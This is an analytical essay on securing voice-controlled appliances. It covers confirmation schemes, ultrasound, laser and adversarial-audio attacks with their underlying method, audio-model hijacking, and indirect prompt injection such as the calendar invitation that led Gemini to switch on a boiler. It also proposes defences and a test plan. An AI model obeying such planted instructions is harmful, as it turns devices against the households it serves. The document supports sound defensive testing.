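Google's smart-home platform lets a manufacturer require a yes/no answer or a PIN for any type of device. According to Google's *Secondary User Verification*, the assistant first sends the command to the manufacturer's software as usual. The software returns an error message requesting confirmation instead of carrying out the command. The assistant asks the user, then sends the command again with the answer attached, and the manufacturer's software decides whether to accept it. On devices without voice, the assistant asks on the screen.

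The manufacturer's software can therefore decide case by case whether to ask for confirmation. Google gives the example of a door that requires confirmation only if the owner's electronic key fob isn't nearby. A range could similarly ask before heating at three in the morning but not at dinner time. This suits a hazard table with separate rows for different states. The software can also repeat the hazard check when it receives the second message.

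| Google's requirement | Commands |
|---|---|
| PIN | Unlocking a lock |
| PIN | Opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window |
| PIN | Switching a camera on or off |
| PIN | Disarming an alarm |
| PIN | Restarting, updating or controlling a router or network |
| Yes/no answer | Setting the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan |
| Nothing | Everything else, including ovens, unless the manufacturer adds a check |

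The mandatory PINs all concern security or privacy. Opening the front door by voice requires a PIN, which guards against a burglar shouting through a window. Heating the oven doesn't require one, so speech from a television programme could turn it on.

A manufacturer that adds a yes/no question for an oven should check what the assistant will ask. In one of Google's examples, the user asks for heat from the air conditioner without giving a temperature, and the assistant asks the user to confirm a setting of 28 degrees. This question is useful because it includes the setting the user left out. But the temperature command for ovens isn't on Google's list of command types that support such detailed questions. In Google's example of the simpler question, the assistant says it is dimming the living-room light and asks "Are you sure?", without mentioning that the command sets the brightness to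 12. A question like that wouldn't show the user that an oven was being set to 250 degrees instead of 200.

Amazon's *Alexa.ConsentManagement.ConsentRequiredReporter Interface 1.0* lets a manufacturer require customers to accept its warnings before they can control any of its devices by voice. Amazon's example is a warning about the fire hazard of turning on an electric heater remotely. The warning may persuade some people to keep the curtains away from the heater, but it can't stop a wrong action months later. A manufacturer can also require verification for a particular command on a particular device by declaring this in the device description it sends to Alexa.

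Amazon has relied on PINs for locks. When Alexa began unlocking doors in 2018, the feature was off by default, and the owner had to enter the Amazon account password and set up a PIN to enable it. The user then had to say the PIN with every request, according to Consumer Reports. Cars can also have a voice code. In Amazon's *Alexa.AuthorizationController Interface 1.0*, the user can wait for Alexa to ask for the code or include it in the request, as in "start my car with PIN 1234". Including it saves time but removes the pause in which the user could notice a mistake. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* also requires Alexa to recognise the speaker's voice before unlocking a car.

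### Saying yes by habit

Most of these checks depend on the user's attention, and people stop attending to the questions when a machine asks about every command. If the hoist misunderstands 1% of commands and asks the user to confirm every one, the right answer is "yes" 99 times out of 100, and the user may say "yes" out of habit to the command it misunderstood.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often people approve a voice assistant's mistakes out of habit. As a rough comparison, controllers in the Vienna air traffic simulation corrected only about half of the entries the recogniser had missed or got wrong. But they were checking labels on a busy screen, and operators who have to answer a question before the load moves may well do better.

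Suppose the hoist's operators also catch half of the errors when asked to confirm a command. At 30 commands an hour, confirming every command would cut the share of wrongly executed commands from 1% to 0.5%, but would require 30 questions an hour. Asking only about the 8% of commands with the lowest confidence, which include nine-tenths of the errors in the previous section's example, would give almost the same protection with 2.4 questions an hour. Errors the hoist never asked about would make up 0.1% of commands, and errors the operators missed would make up another 0.45%, for a total of 0.55%.

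Asking less often may also keep people more alert. In this example, about one question in nine concerns a real error, compared with one in a hundred if the hoist confirms every command. People are used to some clarifying questions. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions, compared with 4% of spontaneous conversation.

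The wording of a question can also keep an absent-minded "yes" from starting an appliance or machine. If a stove asks "left or right?", "yes" doesn't select a burner, so nothing heats up. Similarly, a hoist that may have misheard a command could ask "half a metre or one metre?" instead of "lower one metre?" The operator also needs a way to say "neither", in case the right reading isn't among the options.

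### When there is no time to ask

Spoken confirmation is slow. If the hoist's question takes 2 seconds, the operator's answer 1 second and the language layer's processing of that answer 1.5 seconds, each confirmation takes 4.5 seconds. That may be acceptable before a long descent, but it would be maddening for an operator positioning a load with "down a bit" five times in a row, and dangerous if it delayed a "stop" command.

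Voice control is useful in operating theatres because surgeons have their hands full and can't touch unsterile controls. Designers of these systems faced this problem two decades ago. In one early patent, *Voice command and control medical care system*, the system asks for confirmation and waits for the surgeon's acknowledgement before it carries out a command. Claus and Staggs (2011), in *Systems and methods for voice control of a medical device*, object that a spoken yes or no after each command can cause undesirable delay. Their patent is mainly for machines that remove cataracts, where a voice command might change the power of an ultrasonic needle inside the eye.

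In Claus and Staggs's patent, the check comes before the command. The surgeon says an unusual keyword or presses a foot pedal, and the machine beeps and accepts a command for a limited time before going back to waiting for the keyword. In one version, the surgeon must hold the pedal down while speaking. The check protects against false activation without a confirmation question after the command, but if the machine misrecognizes the command, it carries out the wrong one. The patent also covers conflicts, such as a spoken request for more power while the pedal is set to reduce it. The designer can give one input priority or have the machine ignore both and alert the surgeon.

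A third patent application, from the German endoscope maker Storz, makes the check depend on the danger. *System and method for hazard mitigation in voice-driven control applications* (Wang, Contolini and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of rules that compare each command with the current state of the equipment. If a pump's pressure is already unsafe and a command would raise it further, a rule can warn the staff, block the command or ignore it. Other rules restrict commands when an utterance is suspiciously long or short, or when the microphone has come loose. The design already treats the same words differently in different states, though it doesn't grade commands by hazard and assign a form of confirmation to each grade, as a modern designer might.

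It also includes a clever rule for reducing the delay, which stops the equipment as soon as the user starts to speak, without waiting to recognise the words. On the hoist, if detecting the start of speech took 0.2 seconds, the load would come down less than 3 centimetres before the motor received the signal. With the recogniser, the load comes down 20 centimetres after the end of the word "stop". The drawbacks are that the hoist would also stop whenever the operator greeted a colleague, and that a loud grinder might drown out the start of a shout.

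The European Patent Office (2011) granted Storz a patent on the system. The grant is not evidence that the design prevents injuries, because patent examiners look mainly at whether an invention is new and not obvious. Wang and colleagues report no trials of the design.

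## Testing against hostile sound

Attacks that control a product by sound vary widely in the equipment and access they require. Someone shouting through an open window needs no equipment. Other attacks require a laser with a clear line of sight to the microphone, or a copy of the speech recogniser to practise on.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the household might notice |
|---|---|---|
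| Ordinary speech | A voice or loudspeaker in earshot, perhaps the household's own television | The words |
| Recorded or cloned voice | The same, plus a recording of someone in the household | The words |
| Ultrasound | A special loudspeaker, usually within a few metres | Only the device's response |
| Laser light | A line of sight to the microphone, and careful aim | A spot of light, unless the laser is infrared |
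| Altered recording | A media file that someone plays near the device, and usually full knowledge of the recogniser | Faint noise |
| Hijacking of an audio model | A file or stream that the model takes in, and a copy of the model or a close relative | A slight echo |

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) both assume that attackers can't touch the device or persuade its owner to press anything, but can buy the same model and study it. That assumption is realistic for a mass-produced kitchen range.

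### Ordinary speech and borrowed voices

Sugawara and colleagues point out that voice assistants that don't check who is speaking rely on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep strangers out. A loudspeaker inside the house bypasses these barriers. In early demonstrations, smartphone apps with no special permissions played computer-generated commands to nearby voice assistants. A command in an online video would work the same way. Television already activates devices by accident, and an attacker can choose the words and reach thousands of homes at once.

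Speaker verification, which compares a voice with stored samples of the user's, is the obvious remedy, but early versions were easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues set up Apple's Siri with one computer-generated voice and then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others. Siri accepted 35. Sugawara and colleagues searched through 18 voices from an online service and found one that passed as the owner on each of four phones and tablets. The devices checked only the wake words, so the command could follow in any voice. These stock voices just happened to be close enough, so a clone of the owner's voice should do better.

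A spoken PIN doesn't help much if the attacker can keep guessing. One popular smart lock set no limit on wrong guesses, so a program that read four-digit codes aloud, one every 13 seconds, needed at most 36 hours to open the door. Alexa allowed three wrong guesses before it required the user's phone. A range that uses a PIN should have a similar limit.

### Ultrasound

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, and phones and smart speakers filter it out before they process a recording. But the filter comes after the microphone, and no microphone is perfectly linear. Zhang and colleagues model a microphone's output as

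*output = A × input + B × input²*

where A and B depend on the hardware. Suppose an attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency f whose strength rises and falls with a voice signal m(t):

*input = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)*

Since cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x, the squared term contains ½(1 + m(t))² at low frequencies. Once the filter has removed everything ultrasonic, what remains is

*B × (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²)*

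The middle part is the voice command. The recording now contains ordinary speech, slightly distorted by the last part, although nobody in the room could have heard that speech.

Researchers had already shown in 2015 and 2016 that recognisers could interpret speech too distorted for people to follow. But owners could still hear these "hidden voice commands" as a strange noise and might become suspicious. DolphinAttack made the commands inaudible. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked on nearly all of the 16 device models they tested, at distances from 2 to 175 centimetres, and reached 165 centimetres with an Amazon Echo. Background noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% of the time in street noise.

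*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres. Turning up the volume doesn't extend the distance much, because the attacker's loudspeaker starts to distort and the command becomes audible. Spreading the signal over many loudspeakers reduces this problem, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) cites an array that reached 7.6 metres. Windows block much of the ultrasound, so the equipment probably has to be in the kitchen or just outside an open window. Researchers are still trying to make the equipment easier to carry and hide, as in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025).

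The success of ultrasonic attacks depended more on the microphone and its circuits than on the speech recogniser. Different iPhone models running Siri gave very different results, while two phones of the same model gave similar ones. A manufacturer that changes its microphone supplier therefore has to repeat the ultrasound tests, even if the software stays the same.

### Laser light

Sugawara and colleagues found that a microphone responds to a laser beam of varying brightness as if it were sound. They tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones and a thermostat, and all accepted commands sent by light. Phones and tablets needed up to 60 milliwatts of laser power. A 5-milliwatt beam, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, controlled two smart speakers from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. In a more realistic test, a laser in a bell tower controlled a smart speaker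 on a window sill 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

The attacker has to hit a tiny opening, so the team needed a telescope and a geared tripod to aim. A modified laser flashlight with a wide beam made aiming much easier but worked only up to about 10 metres. The household might also notice the spot of light or hear the device reply. Invisible infrared light also worked, but for safety the team tested it only at about 30 centimetres.

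*How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025) later explained why microphones respond to laser light. The researchers used a vacuum chamber and several colours of laser to separate the possible causes in eight microphones. With blue light, the main cause in seven of them was heated air. The light warms the microphone's membrane, which warms the air next to it. The air expands and contracts with the brightness of the beam, pushing the membrane as sound would. Infrared light mostly passes through the membrane and generates a current in the chip behind it. In six of the eight microphones, this electrical signal was 2 to 100 times as strong as the signal from heating.

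Shielding one part of the microphone is therefore not enough. Some manufacturers cover the chip with opaque resin, which blocks the electrical effect, but when Sugawara and colleagues did this to a microphone, it still responded when the beam hit its membrane. A barrier in front of the opening can protect both parts if it blocks all light, including infrared. A range manufacturer can also place the microphone where a beam from a window cannot reach it directly.

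### Recordings altered by optimisation

Ultrasound and lasers deliver a real spoken command by an unusual route. A different approach makes the recogniser misread a harmless recording. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started with a recording x and a target phrase t, and searched for a small change δ that makes the recogniser output t. In simplified form, the search is

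*minimise |δ|² + c × loss(x + δ, t)*

The first term keeps the change quiet. The loss measures how far the recogniser is from producing the target phrase, and c sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who knows the recogniser's internal values can calculate how each small change to the sound would affect the loss, and use this to improve δ over thousands of steps.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to alter each so that DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, would transcribe it as each of ten different phrases. They succeeded every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They also hid phrases in classical music and altered speech so that the recogniser produced no text. On a voice-controlled kitchen range, this last attack could prevent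 the word "off" from being recognised.

In their demonstration, Carlini and Wagner had two big advantages over someone attacking a real appliance. They knew everything about the recogniser, and they gave it the sound as a file rather than playing it through a loudspeaker to a microphone in a room. A refined version of their changes to the sound was quieter still, but worked reliably only if the recogniser used its simplest method of choosing the text.

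### Through the air without anyone noticing

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, altered recordings to make the recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase when they were played aloud. The method optimised each recording for more than 700 simulated rooms at once and penalised changes that a person could hear over the original sound. A portable loudspeaker then played the result to a laptop. At best, the recogniser produced exactly the target phrase in four of ten plays, compared with none when the simulated rooms were left out.

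Listeners could still hear the change as noise. Making it quieter took exponentially more computation, and Protopopov stopped after a run of about two days. Surprisingly, the attack succeeded more often with a penalty for audible changes, in four of ten plays rather than none. The quieter version had 11.5 hours of computing time and the louder one only an hour, so the extra optimisation may explain some of the improvement. With only ten plays, the quieter version's true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

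An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech must also prepare interference for words that haven't been spoken yet. The system in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) transcribes the first second or more of a sentence, uses a language model to predict how it will continue, and generates interfering sound with a hundredth of the energy of the speech. In the best case, this raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, an open recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%, about three times as much as an earlier method.

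That best case assumes no delay, but the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to generate three seconds of sound. With delays of half a second or one second, error rates average about 18%, compared with 16% for a version of the system that uses no text, so the prediction adds little in realistic conditions. Xie and colleagues didn't test the attack through the air, and it had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, which works differently. The attack can only garble speech, not insert a command, but it is still a threat to an appliance because it could garble a person's command to switch something off.

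### Hijacking models that take sound directly

If a single model turns sound into function calls, an attacker can target the calls directly. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 15-second recordings so that the model's answer contained text they chose, such as a call to download a file. The surrounding software would then carry out the call as though the user had asked for it.

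An attacker doesn't know what the user will say, so each recording was optimised against 100 user instructions and tested on 100 others. The optimisation also rewarded changes that drew the model's attention to the altered sound and away from the user. The changes were shaped like the natural echo of a room to disguise them. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

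Recordings made with open models also triggered unauthorised function calls on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. They succeeded in 58% and 65% of attempts on two agents, and in 41% on a third with a larger language model. A fresh attack would probably succeed less often, because Chen and colleagues used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models. One of the open models, Voxtral-Mini, often prompted the user to confirm before sending an email, which alone cut the success rate of a two-step attack to 59%.

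All of these tests fed sound to the models as data, without a physical device. Playing the recordings through a loudspeaker in a kitchen would probably spoil many of them, as happened in Protopopov's test. But Chen and colleagues didn't design their recordings to be played aloud in a room, and attackers who did might get better results. A kitchen range can make their work harder by accepting only a few seconds of sound after the wake word, which is long enough for a command like "oven to 200" that takes about two seconds. Shortening the altered recording from 15 to 7.5 seconds reduced the attack's success rate, to as low as 63% for one kind of misbehaviour.

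### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound | Ultrasound | Everything audible, and lasers |
| Light barrier | Lasers | All sound |
| Comparison of several microphones | A narrow laser beam | A wide beam, and any sound from a loudspeaker |
| Liveness detection | Recordings, and attackers who can't hear the device | A real person at the window |
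| Speaker verification | Most strangers and television voices | Good clones, and recordings of the user |
| Two different recognisers | Recordings altered to fool one of them | Any clear command, however it arrives |
| Detector of altered audio | The kinds of alteration it was designed for | Ordinary speech, and new kinds of alteration |

Hardware that filters out ultrasound can greatly reduce the problem. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an iPhone 6 Plus carried out none of the ultrasonic commands, though it still reacted to the wake phrase from 2 centimetres away. *SUAD* (2025) describes how devices already on sale could instead jam the attack by constantly emitting their own ultrasound. This stopped more than 98% of attempts with each of three known attack methods and didn't interfere with normal commands. The sound might disturb household pets, since dogs and cats can hear well above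 20 kHz.

Sound from across a room reaches all of a device's microphones, while a narrow laser beam hits only one, so comparing the microphones' signals could reveal a laser attack. The devices that Sugawara and colleagues attacked had several microphones but didn't make this comparison. A microphone array can also estimate where a sound comes from. A kitchen range could use this to ignore speech from the direction of the television, but it would also ignore a cook standing in front of the television.

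**Liveness detection** checks that a person is speaking at that moment. In one simple version, the device asks a random question before a risky action. This works well against someone aiming a laser through a closed window, who can't hear the question, but less well against an attacker who has hidden a microphone in the room and can generate speech. Other versions detect lip movements or use extra sensors, which may be hard to justify on a kitchen appliance.

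**Speaker verification** also has to withstand altered recordings. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested eight verification models with recordings altered to pass as someone else. They trained a neural network to imitate the loudspeaker, room and microphone, and used it when optimising the recordings. This raised the attack's success rate by 17.8 percentage points on average, and at least a third of the altered recordings still worked when played through the air. Even a perfect verifier would be awkward in a kitchen, because it would block guests who want to cook. Anyone should be able to say "off", so the check should apply only to commands that heat something.

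**Two recognisers** help if they are different enough. The interference that Xie and colleagues optimised for Wav2Vec 2.0 also raised the error rate of HuBERT, a similar model, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but it hardly affected Whisper. A cooking range could require two dissimilar recognisers to agree before it heats anything, which would make a false command harder to plant, and switch off if either detects "off", which would make a real "off" command harder to suppress. If each recogniser independently missed 5% of real commands, requiring both to agree would reject nearly 10% of them. A second recogniser does not help against ultrasound, lasers or cloned voices, because both recognisers receive the same clear command.

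Detectors of altered audio have awkwardly high error rates for a household product. Wang and colleagues' detector has an equal error rate of 11.2%, meaning that at one setting it misses 11.2% of attacks and rejects 11.2% of genuine recordings. At that setting, if a household gave its range six commands a day, the detector would wrongly reject about 245 a year. A more lenient setting would reject fewer genuine commands but let more attacks through.

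### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs the attack to get past it. This can be fairly easy with optimised recordings, because the attacker can add the detector's score to the formula being minimised. Defences that compare several models are vulnerable to the same approach. One attack in Wang and colleagues' tests keeps adjusting a recording until it fools every model in a group.

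Chen and colleagues tested ways to detect altered recordings. Their best detector measured how far the model's attention had shifted from the user to the sound, and it caught 93% of the altered recordings. They then simulated an attacker who knew about the detector and shifted the model's attention less. The detector caught only 69% of these recordings, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

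The other defences they tested did badly even against attackers who did not adapt to them. Warning the model about hidden instructions made little difference in most cases. Asking it to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. WaveGuard, an existing detector for attacks on speech recognisers, was only slightly better than guessing. It flags recordings whose interpretation changes after slight distortion, but the echo-like alterations mostly survived it.

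WaveGuard's failure illustrates why a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will handle new ones. A detector learns what distinguishes the attacks in its training data from normal speech, and a new attack may not share those features. Wang and colleagues report that existing detectors lose at least 10% in performance on unfamiliar data. They trained their own detector only on genuine speech so that it wouldn't depend on the features of particular attacks. This approach is sensible, but the 11.2% still comes from attacks they selected.

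Some published scores are also based on very little data. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for ultrasonic commands that classified all its test clips correctly, but only seven of them were attacks. The detector could still miss up to about 35% of future attacks, even if they resembled those seven. Attackers also look for conditions that a test left out, so no number of passed trials can show the limit of what an attacker can achieve.

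### A test plan for the range

The pass criterion should depend on what the range physically does. The plan below assumes that the manufacturer requires a button press at the oven before anything heats up, and all its figures are illustrative. The tester measures the power to each heating element. The range fails if an element switches on without a button press, or if the oven heats to a temperature other than the one on the display. A wrong transcript isn't a failure by itself, but it is worth recording because it helps engineers find the weakness.

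In the first test, the tester uses no sound and sends valid heating commands straight to the controller, as if an attack had already fooled the whole language layer. The tester repeats this for every heating command and device state in the hazard table. Nothing should heat up. The test takes perhaps an afternoon, and its result also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they arrive through the language layer. If the manufacturer offers an alternative to people who can't reach the button, such as a tap on a locked phone, the tester should repeat the test with that alternative.

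The next tests use hostile sound to measure how often an attack gets as far as asking for a button press. This matters because people who often see such requests may start to approve them by habit.

| Attack | Three positions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Television at 3 m; loudspeaker outside an open window; loudspeaker outside a closed window |
| Recorded and cloned voices of the users | 1, 3 and 5 m |
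| Ultrasound | 0.5, 2 and 8 m |
| Altered recordings, made with full knowledge of the recogniser | 1, 3 and 5 m |
| Hijacking recordings, if the range uses an audio model | 1, 3 and 5 m |
| Interference while someone says "off" | 1, 3 and 5 m |

Ultrasound attacks are tested at distances up to slightly more than the 7.6 metres researchers have achieved. Each attack gets 300 trials, with 20 different recordings played at three positions in each of five kitchens. The kitchens should include a small tiled one with a strong echo and a large one that opens onto a living room, and the extractor fan should run in some of the trials. At a minute per trial, the 1,800 trials for all six attacks take 30 hours.

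The tester should also feed the altered recordings directly into the recogniser. If they work there but fail in the kitchen, only the room's acoustics are protecting the range, and a better attack may overcome them. Laser tests should take place in a laboratory with proper eye protection and use visible and infrared light. They can be done from a short distance, because the result depends on how much light reaches the microphone.

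Loud enough noise will make any recogniser miss commands, so interference with "off" needs its own criterion. The tester records how many "off" commands the range misses at each noise level and checks that the knobs still switch off every element.

A safety test should treat a distance as unsafe if even one attack succeeds from it. Sugawara and colleagues counted an attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. That rule suits researchers who want to avoid exaggerating a threat, but it is wrong for a safety test. Under it, the maximum attack distance for one smart speaker was 20 metres, yet at 25 metres the speaker still recognised "open the garage door" in all ten attempts.

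If none of the 300 trials of an attack leads to a request for a button press, the attack's success rate in similar conditions is probably below 1%. An attack with a 1% success rate still has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, so the range should stop listening for a while after several suspicious commands. If a video with a hidden command played at the same time in 100,000 kitchens that had this range, a 1% success rate would lead to about 1,000 requests for a button press.

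Finally, the manufacturer should give the software, the detectors and several ranges to outside specialists for a few weeks and ask them to try to make an element heat up by any method that uses sound or light. Later tests should include any attack that works, even partly. The manufacturer should repeat the sound tests whenever the recogniser or a detector changes, and the ultrasound and laser tests whenever the microphone or its housing changes.

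## Blocking instructions planted in messages and surroundings

An attacker who uses sound has to get that sound to the microphone. But if the assistant that controls a kitchen range also reads its owner's calendar, email or recipes, an attacker anywhere can send it text instead. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

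The attack works because the user's request, the titles of tomorrow's meetings and the manufacturer's instructions all reach the model as one text. Software can label the parts, but the model has only been trained to follow the labels and sometimes fails to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and assistant, just a place to leave content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

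If a machine has a camera, instructions can be planted on physical objects around it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gives as examples a notice on a counter and a label stuck to an appliance. The robot's software reads the words and adds them to its description of the scene, while the user's instruction stays unchanged. In *CHAI* (2025), specially worded signs changed the decisions of models that landed drones, drove cars or tracked objects, with success rates of up to 93%. An oven that uses a camera to recognise dishes might similarly read the text on a ready meal's packaging.

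### The calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions of Gemini. They needed only a laptop and the victim's email address.

The attacks on home devices began with a calendar invitation that had instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, its calendar component fetched the titles and passed them to a central model, which plans tasks and decides which components to run. The title imitated the assistant's internal formatting and contained an instruction to wait for an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", before using Google Home. When the user thanked Gemini for listing the meetings, it turned on the boiler. Other invitations caused Gemini to open the windows and switch on the lights.

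The delay let the attack bypass a safeguard. Google had already isolated the components from each other, and only the central model could start one. But the calendar component had to pass its output, including the planted text, to the central model. When the user replied, the central model started the Google Home component, as it was allowed to do.

Some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, but perhaps not those from a colleague or a former partner. The researchers showed that the attack was possible, but they tested it only on their own accounts and report no success rates, so its reliability is unknown.

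Three of the 14 scenarios involve the home devices. Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by combining its likelihood with its worst impact on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Switching on the boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user; abusive messages |
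| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

They report that 73% of the threats rate as high or critical, but their own list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. They did not run a separate experiment for every scenario. The disinformation attack comes from earlier work by others, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

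The same attack would be rated higher on an oven than on a boiler. On this scale, a boiler coming on counts as a negligible physical effect, and only outcomes that could kill get the top safety score. An oven that starts with a plastic tray inside could kill, so the attack would be rated critical.

### Google's response and the sequel

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and waited while it prepared defences. Google then required users to confirm sensitive operations, including device control, redacted suspicious links, and improved the classifiers that look for malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check the fixes. In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although one of the attacks had turned on a boiler.

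Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of five defences would make the attacks "unlikely" and leave no risk above medium. They scored six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need, and the average was 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would return the window attack to high risk.

A second attack followed within months. SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, found that ordinary message notifications could also hijack Gemini and control home devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. SafeBreach reported this to Google in August 2025, and Google patched it in November. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* explains that what Gemini's security check evaluated differed from what the user perceived,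 so the check accepted consent the user had never knowingly given. The researchers found no evidence of real-world use, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

Google fixed this second attack with better classifiers, but these have to recognise each new way of disguising an instruction. Writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says the problem is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Continual fixes may be tolerable for an email program that Google can update overnight, but a range may stay in a kitchen for 15 years, so its safety shouldn't depend on the manufacturer keeping up with new attacks every month.

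### Commands that nobody meant for the machine

Homes are also full of words that look like commands but that nobody planted. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether smart-home systems can tell these from real requests. They acted out and filmed scenes in a home, including people talking to each other, commands on a television, a fall, and a yoga pose that resembles a fall. For each scene, the system had to act, do nothing or ask the user.

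The pilot has 19 scenarios, two of which are still images for a separate task. The system shouldn't act in 14 of the other 17, so a system that never acts is right 82.4% of the time while ignoring every genuine command and emergency. For some of the systems, the table separates acting when they shouldn't from failing to act when they should.

| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted when needed (of 3) | Accuracy |
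|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Traditional detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Three models with different roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Judge between two models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The detectors respond to a wake word, a body posture or a phrase on a screen. Every scenario contained one of these, so the detectors responded even when they should not have. The models mostly failed to respond when they should have. None of the nine model configurations raised the alarm for the real fall, and only the configuration with a judge carried out either of the two genuine commands. Giving the vision model a transcript made it less safe because the transcripts were noisy.

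The audio-visual model asked the user about almost everything, including the fall, and the benchmark counts a question about a fall as a miss. Asking first would be reasonable if the system called for help when nobody answered. But this model changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenarios when the researchers repeated the test, so its questions were little evidence of good judgement.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend using both kinds of system, for example a motion sensor that detects possible falls and a model that filters out false alarms. But their main figure only weakly supports this. They calculate that always choosing correctly between the detectors and the vision model would give the right answer 94.1% of the time. By the same calculation, always choosing correctly between a system that always acts and one that never acts would score 100%. Making that choice is the hard part,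 and they haven't built a system that does it.

The sample is also tiny. A system that handled 60% of genuine requests would still fail all three about 6% of the time. The researchers also wrote down what a typical detector would do instead of running real ones. The pilot's most useful lesson for a manufacturer is that a test of resistance to planted commands should also include plenty of genuine ones, because otherwise a range that ignores every command to heat would get a top score.

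### Recording where each input came from

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that it matters more whether a sentence's source has the authority to change what the machine does than whether the sentence is malicious, which is what a classifier tries to judge. "Heat the oven to 220" is innocent whether it comes from a recipe or from the cook, but only the cook should be able to start the oven.

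The software must therefore track sources. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) tags each input with the channel, person and device it came from. Anything the model produces inherits the tags of everything that contributed to it, so a paraphrase of an attacker's message still carries the attacker's tag.

The drawback is that tags accumulate. Once an assistant has read one email, a strict system would treat everything it writes in that conversation as partly the work of the email's sender, and the range would have to refuse or ask each time. Tracking the source of each value separately is less restrictive but harder. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that models summarise, translate and reuse content in later sessions, and that outside text can influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the result. The paper's tool analyses records afterwards, which helps an investigator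 but doesn't stop the range from carrying out a planted instruction.

### Letting only the user's request authorise an action

Under a stricter rule, text the model reads can never grant permission. In *AGATE* (2026), permissions come only from settings and approvals outside the conversation, so neither a document nor a remembered conversation can add one. Ordinary code checks each action against these permissions.

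This would have stopped the boiler attack. "Thanks" names no device and asks for nothing, so it authorises nothing, whatever the calendar contains.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested such a rule on models that plan a robot's actions. The user approves a structured description of the task that lists the permitted actions, objects, areas, limits and times. A digital signature protects the description from changes. Each field also lists the sources that may affect it. For example, a trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but text seen by a camera can't change its destination. Ordinary code rejects any action outside the signed task, and a separate check looks for physical danger.

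The researchers used two models as planners and gave each a task together with planted text, such as a printed note with a different destination. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. The code rejected all 109 resulting actions, so none went through with either model.

This is the most relevant 2026 test of these defences for device control, but it was preliminary and ran in software, without a moving robot. The evidence on usefulness is especially thin because the test included only seven legitimate actions. The system accepted all seven, but a system that wrongly rejects up to about 35% of legitimate actions could plausibly do the same.

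The rule also depends on how accurately the task is described. In one early trial, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed task left out that condition, so the code let the robot return anyway. The rule also doesn't catch a misheard command that the user approves without looking.

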